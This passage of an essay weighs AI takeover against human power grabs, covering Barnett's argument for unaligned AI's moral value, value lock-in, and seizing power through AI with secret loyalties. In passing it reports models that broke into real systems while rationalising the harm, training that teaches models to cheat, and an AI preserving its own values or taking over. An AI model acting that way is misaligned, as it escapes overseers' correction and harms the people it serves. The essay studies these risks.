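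His main doubt is about how companies will train future systems, because much of the training may consist of automated tasks that reward only success. That could produce AI systems that want to make progress every minute and avoid anything a task doesn't require. Such systems might fill the universe with things that have almost no value to people.

Evidence since Davidson published his note in January 2025 strengthens this doubt. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 explained away signs that they were doing harm, though they weren't cruel, and Christiano warns that training is teaching models to cheat. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation.

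### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asks whether a civilisation of AI systems that didn't share human preferences would be worse than a human one. On the total utilitarian view, he finds no clear reason to think so:

- Advanced AI systems may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans probably both are, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident.
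- AI systems might enjoy achieving their goals even if those goals seem pointless to us. A desire to make paperclips isn't obviously less worthy than a desire for a luxury watch.
- Most humans aren't utilitarians. People mainly create other conscious beings in order to use them, as they do with farm animals, and many would rather preserve nature than replace it with happy minds.
- AI systems trained on human writing will probably share many of our moral concepts, and they might turn out to be more utilitarian than we are.

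Barnett thinks it matters whether AI kills everyone, and that aligning AI with human preferences is clearly valuable for the people now alive. But he claims that preventing AI from replacing humanity may have little value on a total utilitarian view, because the universe wouldn't be left empty.

Barnett expects most human spending to go on people's own consumption, so that whether AI systems are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious or non-conscious ones are cheaper to use. Two commenters, Ryan and Rohin, disagreed. Ryan replied that consciousness produced as a side effect would hardly matter, because someone who sets out to create good lives could get far more value from the same computing power. For Ryan, the important questions are therefore who would try to do this and whether they would agree with us about which lives are best. Even if two actors both want to create good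 experiences, Ryan thinks what one creates could easily be worth 100 times less by the other's standards.

Barnett answered that an AI system that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that makes somebody else blissful. Ryan doubted that AI systems would want to make themselves blissful, since current training seems more likely to make them care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

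In a simple model from Rohin, there are a million possible values, and humanity holds 1,000 of them and gives each equal weight. If your values are among those 1,000, they get a weight of one in 1,000 when humans are in charge. If an AI system's values are a random selection from the million, yours get an expected weight of one in a million, so a human future looks 1,000 times better to you.

Barnett objected that human values change too. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, he argued, so we can't assume future generations will share our values. He also thinks the aim of creating many good experiences is simple enough that many kinds of intelligent beings could arrive at it. Rohin replied that he still has much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI system, so he expects the humans' values to be closer to his.

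The size of Rohin's gap depends on treating an AI system's values as random. If there is a 10% chance that training on human writing gives the system humanity's whole mixture of values, the expected weight of your values rises to about one in 10,000. A human future would then be about 10 times better than an AI future, rather than 1,000 times better. The AI future would still be a large loss, and nobody knows whether 10% is realistic.

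An AI system wouldn't need to share all our values for the result to be tolerable. MacAskill suggests that a system that cared a little about humanity might take over without violence and let people keep a flourishing society on Earth. Ideally, he would like AI systems to aim at whatever is actually good. A system with slightly wrong moral values will probably try to preserve them, but one with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about ethics might eventually correct itself. He doubts companies will build such systems, because they want models to make predictable moral judgments and avoid controversy. A system that acted on its own moral conclusions might also be harder to control.

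### How the first holders could keep power

Who holds power first matters more if they can keep it for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would require extraordinary reliability, since an institution with a constant yearly risk of collapse would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk were about one in 1.4 million.

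Such an institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. Written rules don't cover every situation, but the institution could store whole minds, human or artificial, and ask them to judge new cases. If it kept copies in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

It would also have to carry those values out. Human officials also want other things, such as status or their own survival. AI systems could do all the work instead, and their designers could test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts. This requires a reliable way to align AI with a chosen set of values, which doesn't exist yet. If people keep building more capable systems without one, Finnveden and his co-authors think the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to normal human politics.

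Even well-aligned systems might change their values as they learn. Besides checking decisions against the original versions, the institution could have many copies vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But voting wouldn't help if the same argument persuaded every copy. A very cautious institution could try to prevent this by stopping all research in philosophy.

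Finally, the institution would have to resist disruption. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or escaping into space. With energy sources that didn't need sunlight, it could survive an asteroid impact that darkened the sky for years. A more powerful alien civilisation could still defeat it, and it would eventually run out of usable resources.

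Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they couldn't later change. But values might stabilise without anyone planning it, if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

One way to reduce the danger is to make early decisions temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill also gives the example of Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and permanent ones took effect about nine years later. He suggests a similar approach to AI rights and the ownership of space.

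### Who controls advanced AI in 2026

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems with a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies decide how those systems use that discretion. Even in the leading companies, he said, only a few people are primarily responsible for the models' character. Anthropic's founders keep voting control of their company, and the safety audits in the White House accord don't give the public a say in what the models value.

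This is still far from control of the world, because the companies compete with one another and governments can regulate them. But in November 2026, Stefan Torges wrote for Forethought that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage in taking over.

MacAskill's essay on improving the future summarises three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. Someone could give the systems secret loyalties that tests didn't detect. A small group could also keep the best tools for strategy, hacking or weapons development to itself. The essay recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them thoroughly, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

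A company or country might take power without a coup. Very little of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first claimed most of the solar system could outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written by the organiser of the 2025 workshop on life after AGI, says that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected. It adds that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights survived.

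### Should a person with good values seek power?

If the best futures are a narrow target and few people will aim at it, someone with good values might conclude that they should get as much power as they can. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer with illustrative numbers.

Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power, and almost nobody else will ever come to share your values. The future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. That fraction is larger than your share of the power because you might influence major decisions or trade with others. If you spend your life seeking power and increase your share a hundredfold, you will raise the fraction to a millionth.

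Suppose instead that many people would come to share the correct moral view under good conditions, that humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and that the future will be worth 10% of the best possible one if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then also adds one millionth of the value of the best possible future (0.00001 × 0.1). MacAskill thinks a person who devotes their life to the problem can add more than that, so cooperative work has more impact in this case than seeking power has in the other.

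That estimate may be reasonable for someone working on a neglected problem, but it can't be true for everyone. If 20,000 people each reduced the risk by one in 100,000, they would eliminate the 20% risk. The comparison also depends on how likely each case is. Someone who thinks failure to converge is nine times as likely as broad convergence should favour cooperative work only if it achieves more than nine times as much when convergence happens. MacAskill's further reason, which he calls much more debatable, is that he would probably care more about the far future if there were broad convergence.

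Someone with a hundred times as much influence could also use it for cooperative work, such as reducing the risk of extinction or defending democracy. So the numbers are better evidence against seeking power to impose your own values than against seeking influence at all.

A larger problem is that the reply fails if you are already extremely powerful, as Forethought concedes in a footnote. The only assumption that varies in the table is how much power a person starts with.

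| Starting share of world power | Value added by a hundredfold increase, without convergence | Rise in the chance of survival needed to match it, with convergence |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.0001% | 0.001 percentage points |
| One millionth | 0.1% | 1 percentage point |
| One hundred-thousandth | 1% | 10 percentage points |
| One ten-thousandth | 10% | 99 percentage points, though only 20 are available |

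Powerful people can do more than others to prevent extinction, and can also improve the futures in which humanity survives. But in the last row, they would have to raise the value of those futures from 10% to about 22% of the best possible to match what they could gain by seeking power. The argument is therefore weakest for the leaders of governments and AI companies, whose decisions about power matter most.

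MacAskill gives other reasons that also apply to them. People usually achieve more when they pursue things others also want, because others will resist attempts to take their power. Someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be would prefer more for everyone to a larger share for one person. People should also doubt whether they would use great power as well as they now expect.

That doubt could be decisive. Suppose a new ruler would create the best possible future (with a value of 1) if power didn't corrupt them, and an equally bad one (−1) if it did. Suppose also that leaving things alone has an expected value of 0.08. Even if the takeover were certain to succeed, it would be worthwhile only if the ruler had more than a 54% chance of staying uncorrupted. Most people who wanted to rule would probably think their chances were better than that. Althaus and Baumann note that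 many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

MacAskill doesn't think these reasons rule out seeking influence. Campaigners against slavery and for women's right to vote, for example, spent decades building influence. He recommends methods that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. He also favours giving power to others and building institutions that distribute it.
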